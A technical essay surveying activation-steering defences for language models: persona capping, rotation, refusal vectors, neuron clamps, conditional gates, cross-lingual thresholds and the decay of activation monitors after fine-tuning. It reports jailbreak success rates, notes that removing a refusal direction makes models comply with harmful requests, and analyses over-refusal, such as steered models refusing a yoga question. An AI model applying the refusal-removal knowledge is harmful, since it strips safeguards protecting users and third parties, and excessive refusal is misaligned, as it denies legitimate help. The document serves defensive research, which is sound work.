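The best evidence for capping comes from work on models' personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models slip out of the helpful-assistant character they are trained to play. They had three models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as a gamer or an oracle, and again while behaving normally. They then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average normal one and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

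A high score is good on this axis, so the cap is a floor:

h′ = h − min(h·v − m, 0)v

When the score is below m, the bracket is negative, and subtracting it raises the score to exactly m. Replacing min with max gives the ceiling in the table above, which a developer would want for violence. Lu and colleagues mention the ceiling in a footnote, but their experiments use the floor.

To set m, they measured scores on 912,000 answers, some in the normal persona and some in other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. It was also close to the average score for normal answers, so the floor presumably gives many ordinary answers a small push too.

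Capping was tested on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Each prompt combined a harmful persona with a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That is a good result for so simple an edit, but the protection is far from complete. Before steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time across the paper's three models. A 60 per cent reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of attempts successful. The researchers also chose the layers and the percentile using the same tests, so the published figures may slightly overstate the protection.

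The transcripts show more clearly what a reader would notice. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user who spoke of leaving the world behind. When the same messages were replayed with capping, Llama suggested that the user also seek out other people, and later recognised signs of serious distress. In another, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. Adding the Assistant direction, without capping, had a similar effect. Asked in the persona of an eco-extremist how to disrupt harmful businesses, Llama suggested boycotts instead of vandalism. This is encouraging for content suppression because the reader still gets an answer.

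A cap leaves harmless text alone only if the text resembles the examples used to set the limit. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using smaller samples of roles and questions. English was the only language in which the model's ordinary state lay above the English floor. In the other 30, the cap would therefore steer even normal answers, most strongly in the languages with the least text on the web.

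The direction also varied by language. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues measured where the activations lay but did not run the cap in other languages, so the harm to the answers is unknown. But a violence limit set on encyclopedia articles could similarly be wrong for crime fiction, so the developer should measure scores on the kinds of text that users will request.

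### Keeping the activation's length

Subtraction, projection and capping can all change an activation's length. This matters because current models rescale the vector to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step. In the example, projection shortens the violent activation from 3.61 to 2, so the topic entry is much larger after rescaling than it would have been without projection. When an activation has thousands of entries, removing one component usually changes its length very little. But after a very large subtraction, the rescaled activation may contain little besides the developer's vector.

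In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) rotate the activation to keep its length unchanged. They prove that the practical formula of Angular Steering, an earlier rotation method, changes the length, while theirs does not. They rotate in the plane that contains the steering direction and the main direction in which the difference vectors vary across layers.

They also rotate only at certain layers. At each layer, they average the activations over 416 harmful prompts and over 416 harmless ones, then measure both averages along v. They steer the layer only if one average is positive and the other negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, both averages were near zero in the early layers and had opposite signs in the middle ones.

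The rule is easy to apply but stricter than necessary. It excludes a layer with averages of 1 and 5, even though these separate the prompts as well as averages of −2 and 2 do if the spread is the same.

Dang and Ngo tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They tried rotation angles around the full circle in 10-degree steps and measured perplexity, which rises when a model is less certain of its words. With their method, perplexity never exceeded their warning level of 2.0, whereas with Angular Steering it often did, especially on the smaller models. Their method also preserved capability. Qwen2.5-3B scored 88 per cent on 100 mathematics problems both with and without the rotation, and zero with plain vector addition.

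That zero probably makes rotation look better than it is. Addition also scored zero or close to it on every benchmark with both Gemma models, which suggests that the added vector was far too strong for them. A fairer comparison would reduce its strength until the models could write properly again. Differences of a few points also mean little, because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

The larger gap is that the control tests measured how well rotation switched refusals *off*, which it did more reliably than the older edits. The results show that rotation can change behaviour without ruining the text, but not that it can remove unwanted content, such as gore in a history lesson.

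### Removing content and inducing refusal

The edits so far act on the content. To make a model decline instead, the developer adds a refusal direction r:

h′ = h + r

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a vector r by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They read the activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Adding r at one layer made chat models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

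In the two-entry example, refusal would need a third entry. Adding one unit of refusal to a violent activation changes it from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 1). The violence score is still 3, and the edit changes only how the model responds.

Experiments support distinguishing harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper on safety in many languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for harmfulness at a token in the request and a different direction for refusal at a token after the request. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

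Subtracting a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests is risky because the direction can capture refusal along with the content. At the tokens that Arditi and colleagues used, it is a direction for refusal, and removing it made the models comply with harmful requests. Before deploying any direction, the developer should try both adding and subtracting it and read the model's answers.

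*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that using a separate refusal direction for each type of request did little to make refusal more precise. The study used 11 sets of prompts, covering hate speech and crime but also questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off. As the strength increased, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The style of refusal did change, with one direction making the model talk about policy and another making it ask for clarification.

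A "hate speech refusal" direction mostly makes the model refuse, whatever the subject. That may be acceptable when the request itself is harmful and something else determines when to apply the edit, but it doesn't help the reader who asked about revolutions.

### Tripwire and the cost of a permanent alarm

*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) induces refusal through individual neurons. These researchers are a different group from the one *Minionese* describes. A neuron here is one entry in the vectors inside a layer's feed-forward step. Its value is w·x, a weighted sum of the incoming activation x, plus a constant bias b if the model has one.

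One method uses a statistical test, corrected for the large number of neurons, to find those that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. It discards neurons that are also very active on general-knowledge questions and keeps the 2,500 that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, which is 0.23 per cent of the total in Qwen2.5-7B. While the model runs, the method holds each of these neurons at its average value for harmful prompts, at every token. Later layers therefore receive a steady signal that the request is harmful, whatever the wording of the prompt.

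An operator can also write the same clamp into the model file. Setting w to zero removes the neuron's dependence on its input, and setting b to the harmful average then fixes its value, w·x + b, at that average. Arditi and colleagues show that projection is similarly equivalent to removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. With either edit, the operator doesn't need to run a hook, but the change is permanent and applies to every user.

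Zhao and colleagues measured how often four kinds of jailbreak succeeded. They also measured conversational quality on MT-Bench, a set of harmless tasks scored out of 10, and how often the model refused those tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0.0% |
| Clamp only when a detector flags the prompt | 0.5% | 6.48 | 3.1% |
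| Clamp always on, in the weights | 0.3% | 4.84 | 31.3% |

The detector is a simple classifier that reads the same neurons. With it, attack success fell to 2.0 per cent or less on all four models tested, at a small cost in quality. The abstract's figure for that cost, 0.5 to 5.3 per cent, describes this version only. Leaving the clamp on all the time stopped hardly any more attacks, but it made the model refuse nearly a third of harmless tasks. (The count relies on words such as "cannot", so it is approximate.)

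The permanent clamp produced the same false alarm in the chosen neurons on every prompt, yet, perhaps surprisingly, the model still answered most harmless tasks. The rest of the prompt evidently still affected whether it refused. The results also show how much the detector, rather than the careful choice of neurons, limits Tripwire's side effects.

### Steering towards an alternative

A refusal alone can be a poor answer to a harmful request. Someone who asks how to hurt a colleague, for example, might be better served by a refusal followed by advice on handling the conflict. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses two directions to produce this kind of reply, and steers only when a detector flags the prompt.

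Their refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average on harmful prompts that it answers. Since both sets of prompts are harmful, the harmful content should largely cancel. For the other direction, they had the model refuse the same harmful prompts once in a single bare sentence and once with a reason and a safe alternative. Subtracting the activations for the bare replies from those for the fuller ones gives a direction for explaining and redirecting, and they project the refusal direction out of it so the two don't overlap.

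The strengths change as the model writes. For Llama-3.1-8B, at token i of a maximum of 512, they are:

- refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))
- alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The refusal push falls from 1.5 at the first token to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative push rises from 1.0 to 1.5. At the limit they would be 0 and 2. The reply should therefore open with a refusal and then move on to something useful.

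On four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the share of replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4 to 61.1 per cent. But among all replies offering an alternative, the share whose alternative contained harmful material also rose, from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. Because far more replies offered an alternative, those with a harmful one rose from about 2 to about 13 per cent of all replies. This increase is a reason for operators worried about dangerous instructions to hesitate, despite the gain in safe alternatives.

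The refusal direction helps to limit harmful alternatives. With the alternative direction alone, 24.9 per cent of the alternatives were harmful and only 50.0 per cent of replies offered a safe one. Qwen2.5-7B already offered a safe alternative 84.3 per cent of the time, and with ALTSTEER the figure fell slightly to 83.1 per cent. The method is mainly useful for models that refuse curtly.

With this approach, the model would still refuse our reader of history before helping them. Ghosh and colleagues' SafeSteer comes closer to what that reader needs, since it steers towards safe content without requiring a refusal.

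### Choosing the layers

Edits are usually made at a middle layer partly because an edit made too late leaves few layers to turn the change into different words. Kwon and colleagues used layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the neurons they selected were most numerous in layers 12 to 16 and rare in the early layers.

The right number of layers to edit depends on the type of edit. Arditi and colleagues add their refusal vector only at the layer they took it from. A vector added or subtracted at several layers accumulates in the residual stream, so subtracting 2 at each of eight layers removes about 16 in total, unless the layers in between add some of it back. Capping doesn't accumulate, because once the score is at the limit, a second cap does nothing unless the layer in between has pushed the score past it again.

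Repeating a cap or a projection is therefore fairly safe, and often necessary. Arditi and colleagues project at every layer so that no later layer can restore what an earlier edit removed. Lu and colleagues found that capping helped only when they applied it at several layers at once. It worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, later than most work on addition would suggest.

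A strength that works for one model is a poor guide to what another model needs. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 on Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B, both with a direction of length one. Lu and colleagues made their additions easier to compare by scaling them to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer.

### Editing the prompt or every new token

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the software stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them when processing later tokens. If the developer edits only the activations of the prompt tokens, the change reaches the answer through these stored results. This takes little compute and avoids directly editing the activations of new tokens. But the edit's influence is likely to weaken as the answer grows, since the model can also draw on more unedited text for each new token.

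Editing every generated token keeps the steering active throughout the answer. Lu and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all edit every token in both the prompt and the answer. With a fixed subtraction, any damage also recurs at each step, and the model continues from any strange word it has already produced. A schedule like ALTSTEER's is one way to reduce the steering over time.

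For content that a user merely dislikes, editing activations only on the prompt tokens is unlikely to be enough. A question about revolutions contains hardly any violence, so a cap applied to it would probably remove nothing. The violence appears several sentences into the answer, when the model describes the executions. A cap applied to every generated token can leave the explanation of the revolution's causes unchanged and take effect when the model reaches the executions.

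## Quantile and similarity thresholds for deciding when to intervene

Capping intervenes only when a text's content score passes the limit. Subtraction and refusal steering apply to every prompt, so they also change answers that needed no change. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters to name two countries that use the euro. The model refused when they added a refusal vector to its activations. When they withheld the vector from harmless prompts, it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

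A gate is a rule for deciding, for each prompt or token, whether to apply the edit. It can stop the edit from making the model's ordinary answers worse but, as the euro example shows, it can't improve them. Most gates reduce the prompt to a single score and compare it with a threshold.

### Building a gate

One simple gate scores a prompt by how closely its activation resembles the average activation of unwanted texts. To set the threshold, the developer scores a large set of harmless prompts and picks a value that few of them exceed:

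```python
def score(prompt):
    return cosine(activation(prompt), unwanted_mean)

cutoff = np.quantile([score(p) for p in harmless_prompts], 0.98)

if score(new_prompt) > cutoff:
    apply_edit()
```

Here `activation` returns the model's activation for the prompt at the chosen layer, and `unwanted_mean` is the average over the unwanted texts. The 0.98 quantile is the score that 98 per cent of the harmless prompts fall below. If it is 0.62, a request scoring 0.31 for a bread recipe gets the model's normal answer, while a request scoring 0.71 to describe the sack of a city triggers the edit.

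A percentile threshold is easier to choose than a raw score, because a cosine similarity of 0.62 may be extreme at one layer and ordinary at another. At either layer, a cut-off at the 98th percentile of scores from a reference set of harmless prompts should flag about 2 per cent of other harmless prompts, but only if they resemble those in the reference set.

The reference set also has to be large. With 200 prompts, only four lie above the 98th percentile, and the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from the intended 2 per cent by about one percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the typical error falls to about 0.3 points.

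This kind of score reflects topic as well as harm, even with matched pairs. Pairing cancels the topic only from the difference between harmful and harmless texts, but the gate uses the harmful average alone, so a peaceful question about a war could score fairly high. This is a fault for a developer screening out violent requests, but it may be an advantage for the reader who asks about historical revolutions, since the question contains no violence and its topic is the main clue that the answer will contain some.

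### Low percentiles for distances, high ones for similarities

The personalized method from ICLR 2026 uses a gate of this kind, with a separate average and cut-off for each content category. According to PaperNotes's summary of *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention*, it measures the cosine distance d(X) between a prompt's activation X and the mean harmful activation. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a small distance means a close resemblance. The method edits the activation if

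d(X) ≤ T

where T is the cut-off. PaperNotes gives T as the 98th percentile of the harmless prompts' distances, which can't be right if the aim is to leave harmless prompts alone. By definition, 98 per cent of the harmless prompts have a distance at or below that value, so the gate would open for nearly all of them.

Some invented scores show where the mistake comes from:

| Measure | 2nd percentile of harmless prompts | 98th percentile of harmless prompts |
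|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The 2 per cent of harmless prompts that most resemble the harmful average have similarities above 0.62, or distances below 0.38. A gate that flags only these of the harmless prompts needs a threshold at the 98th percentile of similarity or the 2nd percentile of distance. With a threshold at the 98th percentile of distance, 0.85, it would flag all but the 2 per cent of harmless prompts that least resemble the harmful average.

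PaperNotes also explains that the cut-off is meant to select prompts abnormally close to the harmful region, so the intended value is almost certainly the 2nd percentile of distance. Implementers can catch the error by counting the harmless prompts the gate flags. The method's strength also drops to zero beyond a second distance, γ, so a small enough γ would protect harmless prompts even with the wrong percentile.

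PaperNotes attributes the method's result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the gate. It lists accuracies of 80.23 and 80.12 per cent but doesn't specify which was measured with the method and which without. This hardly matters, because the difference is only one or two of the benchmark's 1,319 test problems.

The GSM8K result is evidence more about the gate than about the edit. A problem about sharing apples is far from the average violent text, so a working gate stays shut and the model answers as it would without the method. To learn how the edit affects mathematical ability, the researchers would have to force the gate open or use problems that resemble the unwanted content, such as ones about battlefield casualties. In the earlier comparison of methods, on questions where the gate presumably opened, utility fell more than the GSM8K figures suggest, although the paper's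 abstract claims minimal impact on helpfulness.

### Why most interventions can be mistakes

A 2 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but the number of false alarms also depends on how many prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, and 1 per cent of them would lead to content that the user doesn't want. The gate catches 90 per cent of those and flags 2 per cent of the rest:

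| Gate's decision | Would lead to unwanted content | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90 | 198 |
| Leave alone | 10 | 9,702 |

The gate opens 288 times and is right 90 times, or 31 per cent of the time. In general, the share of interventions that are right, called precision, is

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

where p is the share of prompts that lead to unwanted content, r is the share of those that the gate catches, and q is its false-alarm rate. When p is small, precision depends mostly on q. If a stricter cut-off at the 99.8th percentile caught only 75 of the 100 prompts, it would flag about 20 harmless ones, and 79 per cent of its interventions would be right.

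Whether the stricter cut-off is better depends on what the edit does. If the edit makes the model refuse, the looser cut-off leads it to turn away 198 people with innocent questions, so the stricter one is probably better despite its 15 extra misses. A cap on violence does much less harm when applied by mistake, because an answer about apples has little violence to remove. A developer can therefore use a looser cut-off with a gentle edit.

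The mix of prompts matters just as much. A history student might ask about wars so often that 20 per cent of their prompts lead to violent passages. Over 10,000 of that student's prompts, the looser gate would intervene correctly 1,800 times and mistakenly 160 times, a precision of 92 per cent. A deployer therefore can't work out a gate's precision on their own traffic from its published error rates alone.

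### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The condition vector c helps decide whether the prompt is of a certain kind, and if it is, the behaviour vector v changes what the model does. In their main experiments, v is a refusal vector.

To compute a condition vector c for harmful requests, they had a language model write 4,050 prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, centred the averages and took the leading principal component as c. Since the harmless prompts were chosen at random, c can reflect differences in topic and style as well as harm.

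At run time, the gate compares the activation h with its projection onto c:

sim(h, proj_c h) = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The right-hand side is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so the score measures how strongly the activation lines up with c in either direction. In practice, the method first passes the projection through tanh, which compresses large values. If the score is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, the model adds v in every later pass. Otherwise, it runs as usual.

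Some gates open when the score is below the threshold rather than above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the gate reads layer 7 and opens when the score is below 0.048, because harmful prompts align with c less than harmless ones do at that layer. Nobody could guess this threshold from the idea of similarity alone, since a cosine of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees.

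Lee and colleagues find the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison by trying combinations on the training prompts and keeping the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate catches. F1 penalises a gate that does badly on either measure, but precision depends on the mix of prompts, so F1 does too. Their training data has one harmless prompt for every harmful one. The two cut-offs from the previous example show what this does to the choice:

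| Cut-off | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1, equal numbers | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Stricter | 75% | 0.2% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

A search on balanced data yields a looser cut-off than a search on realistic traffic would. A deployer can correct for this without collecting more data by giving each harmless prompt a weight of 99 in the F1 calculation.

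The researchers tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that the search hadn't used. These are the refusal rates for three of their seven models:

| Model | Harmful, without CAST | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, without CAST | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

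For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained extensively for safety, refused 88.4 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.0 per cent of the harmless ones. CAST brought much weaker models to about the same level without changing their weights. The researchers say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that the grid search takes up most of that time.

CAST's results would be less impressive on real traffic. On 10,000 prompts of which 1 per cent are harmful, CAST would add about 45 correct refusals and about 218 mistaken ones for Qwen, and 64 correct refusals and 139 mistaken ones for Hermes. These estimates are rough, since CAST made Hermes refuse only seven more harmless prompts in the test. An operator who sees few harmful requests might reasonably decide that the mistaken refusals outweigh the benefit.

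### Separate conditions for separate topics

CAST can also use a separate condition vector for each content category. Lee and colleagues took 1,200 ordinary prompts and had a model rewrite each in five ways: as sexual content, hate speech, crime planning, a request for a legal opinion and a health question. For each category, they computed a vector that distinguished it from the other four and from the original prompts. This is harder than distinguishing it from harmless prompts alone, but it makes the vector less likely to respond to any unusual prompt.

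Developers can combine conditions into rules, such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion." Each condition has its own threshold and may read a different layer. Such rules made Llama 3.1 refuse legal and health questions in addition to the hate speech and crime prompts it already refused, while it still answered ordinary prompts. Rules that both added and removed refusals worked less well because the edits partly cancelled each other out.

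An "or" rule flags a prompt when any of its conditions does, so each added condition can raise the false alarm rate. If five conditions each independently flag 2 per cent of harmless prompts, together they flag 9.6 per cent. To keep the total near 2 per cent, the developer would need to set each cut-off at about the 99.6th percentile. Estimating that percentile takes a larger reference set, since only one harmless prompt in 250 lies above it.

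Reversing CAST's threshold comparison makes it steer exactly the prompts it previously left alone. A developer could use this to build a health assistant that refuses everything except health questions. In tests, models restricted to one topic this way also refused kinds of request missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware. The restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is less like the other topics.

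Lee and colleagues also suggest using the same conditions to switch other kinds of steering on and off. For users who want a milder answer instead of a refusal, a developer could replace the refusal vector with a violence direction.

### Thresholds on sparse features

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) set many small thresholds instead of one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all close to zero for any given token. They trained it on the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were more than very weakly active, and 134 of those responded to meaningful words, such as ones about crime and evading the police. The other 339 responded to punctuation, stock phrases and the like.

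Each of the 134 features fires when its value passes its own threshold. The researchers tried setting the threshold at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the feature's values, at their mean plus some number of standard deviations, and at their maximum. They calculated these from the harmful training prompts, so the percentiles mean something different from the ones above. A feature with its threshold at the 95th percentile fires on 5 per cent of the tokens in harmful prompts, but the percentile doesn't show how often it will fire on those in harmless prompts.

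Percentile thresholds can also fail on features that are usually zero. If a feature is zero for 97 per cent of tokens, its 90th and 95th percentiles are both zero, so any activity counts as firing. A threshold set at the mean plus a few standard deviations avoids this problem, and it was the best choice for every rule that worked at all.

The rules for combining the features made a large difference. The results below come from 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, with the best threshold that the researchers found for each rule:

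| Rule for blocking the prompt | Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature fires on any token | mean + 3.5 s.d. | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | mean + 3 s.d. | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features fire on one token | mean + 2.5 s.d. | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Every feature fires somewhere | 95th percentile | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Requiring eight features to activate on the same token worked best, presumably because a word that activates eight crime-related features is rarely harmless. The rule would still work poorly as a general filter, because if one prompt in a hundred were harmful, only about 4 per cent of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. Llama Guard 3, a small separate classifier used for comparison, caught just 39.2 per cent of the harmful prompts but blocked none of the harmless ones. An autoencoder trained on a later layer,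 where models represent more abstract content, might do better.

Aswal and Hudelot block the prompt or push the model towards a refusal without editing its activations. One could equally well use their features to decide when to edit activations.

The rule in the top row fails because it gives the gate so many chances to be wrong. Each of the 134 features rarely fires on a given token, but a prompt contains many tokens. Any gate that checks every token as the model writes has the same problem. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per token, an answer of 300 tokens would almost certainly set it off at least once. (Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, which reduces the number of separate chances, but not by enough.)

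One remedy is to score whole answers in the reference set. The developer has the model answer harmless prompts, records the highest token score in each answer, and sets the cut-off at the 98th percentile of those maximums. About 2 per cent of harmless answers would then trigger the gate. Scoring whole answers matters most for a gate like CAST's, which keeps steering once it has opened. If the edit applies only to the token that triggered it, a false alarm does much less harm.

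### When scores shift between languages

A threshold can fail even when the score still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found this in languages with little text on the web. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages but only 43.9 per cent in six others, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

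The researchers tested whether this was because the models don't recognise harm in those six languages. They computed a harmfulness direction from the ten widely used languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, and even the worst results were well above chance. But harmful prompts in the six languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse.

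A cut-off taken from English would miss many of these prompts for the same reason. Aziz and colleagues therefore keep what the gate learned from widely used languages but move the cut-off. The gate is a small classifier that uses ten directions derived from those languages. For each new language, they add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to its training data and choose the cut-off with the best F1. With a single direction, even one or two examples of each kind often improved the gate's F1.

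They set the strength separately, from quartiles. Let Q₇₅ be the 75th percentile of the harmful prompts' scores in the widely used languages, and Q₂₅ the 25th percentile of the harmless ones. The strength is

λ = Q₇₅(harmful) − Q₂₅(harmless)

If Q₇₅ were 9 and Q₂₅ were 2, λ would be 7. Adding 7 units of the direction raises a prompt from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful ones, which should be enough to make the model refuse. A few extreme scores barely affect the quartiles, and the quartiles scale with the size of a model's activations, so developers don't have to find a strength for each model by trial and error. A developer who wanted to suppress content could subtract the same amount, though a smaller gap, such as the one between the two medians, might be safer for milder edits.

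Unlike the gates above, this one edits every prompt. It adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a prompt and removes it otherwise. Removing the direction reduces needless refusals, but when the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the model loses the signal that might have led it to refuse. This may be why the method reduced refusals of harmful prompts on Llama before the researchers added examples from the new languages. In Swahili, for instance, the refusal rate fell from 38.6 to 29.0 per cent.

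Aziz and colleagues measure success as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Averaged over the three models and six languages, the unmodified models scored 34.0, CAST scored 33.6 and the new method scored 54.5, with both methods given the same added examples. CAST refused more harmful prompts than the unmodified models but also more harmless ones, so its average score was no better. The new method's gate also added less delay than CAST, 0.7 to 2.2 per cent against 3.4 to 13.6 per cent.

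The researchers also checked why some harmful prompts still got an answer. For Gemma, the gate had failed to open in 93.7 per cent of these cases, so a better threshold would help. For Qwen, it had failed to open in only 32.2 per cent. In Qwen's other cases, the gate opened and the edit was applied, but the model answered anyway, so changing the threshold would not help. An operator can make the same diagnosis by logging whether the gate opened for each bad answer.

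### Recalibrating after the model changes

Operators often fine-tune a model after setting up a gate, or quantize it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Either change can shift the activations that the gate reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much such changes degrade linear probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse.

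Duan trained the probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the updated models' activations. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Probes with a big drop | Probes that failed |
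|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 53.8% | 13.75% |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model, and QLoRA does the same to a quantized model. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference. The kind of probe mattered a great deal. Big drops occurred in 57.1 per cent of tests for private information and 7.9 per cent of those for requests to refuse. For harmful requests, the figure was 35.9 per cent, and the median loss of recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points.

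The quantization results are more reassuring about the direction than about the threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update lowered every score by 0.1, AUC would not change, but a gate with a fixed cut-off might stop opening altogether. After any update, including quantization, the operator should run the harmless reference prompts through the new model and recompute the percentile, which requires no new labels and only one pass per prompt.

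Duan recommends retesting every monitor after any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, and found that most stale probes were no longer aligned with the model, although its activations still contained the information they needed. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels or retraining by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a test of 216, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC.

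Duan tested only probes, not steering gates. The map lets an old gate read the new model's activations, but steering must also change those activations, and the old steering direction may point the wrong way in the new model. A developer who has kept the contrast pairs can avoid this problem by running them through the updated model and recomputing the averages, the direction and the cut-off.

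## Varying the strength with the input

A yes-or-no gate can treat two nearly identical prompts very differently. With a cut-off of 0.62, a prompt that scores 0.619 gets the model's normal answer, while a rewording that scores 0.621 gets the full edit. The gate also applies the edit at the same strength to every prompt above the cut-off, so prompts that score 0.63 and 0.90 are treated alike, although the second resembles the unwanted texts far more closely.

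Both problems go away if the strength is a function of the activation. Capping already works this way, since it removes only the excess over a limit. Researchers have since tried more elaborate functions, which leave the model's weights unchanged but require fitting something else to examples, such as a classifier, a small network or a matrix.

### A strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, calculate a number g between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer, and apply that fraction of the edit:

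h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

T can be any steering edit. If T subtracts cv, the formula becomes h′ = h − g(h)cv, so the strength is c times g. The method, known as DSAS, gets g from a logistic probe:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Training sets the weights θ and the constant b. A token for which θ·h + b is −0.1 gets 47.5 per cent of the edit and one at 0.1 gets 52.5 per cent, whereas a hard gate would leave the first unchanged and apply the full edit to the second. A token at −4 gets less than 2 per cent. However, g never reaches zero, so harmless tokens are still edited slightly at every steered layer.

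In the main experiments, the researchers tried to reduce toxic language. They trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and used another 32 harmless ones to compute the edit. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained on each sentence's average activation. They also reduced these averages to five principal components, because a probe trained on 64 examples with thousands of entries each can separate almost any two sets by chance.

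They then varied the strength and reported the lowest toxicity they could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5 per cent or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3 per cent. One of the edits was LinEAS, which learns a scaling and a shift for each entry of the activation. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell from 25.5 per cent to 9.8 with LinEAS alone and to 4.0 with DSAS added. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to 59.2 with LinEAS alone and to 59.5 with DSAS added. The gain was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where adding DSAS lowered toxicity from 15.6 to 12.8 per cent.

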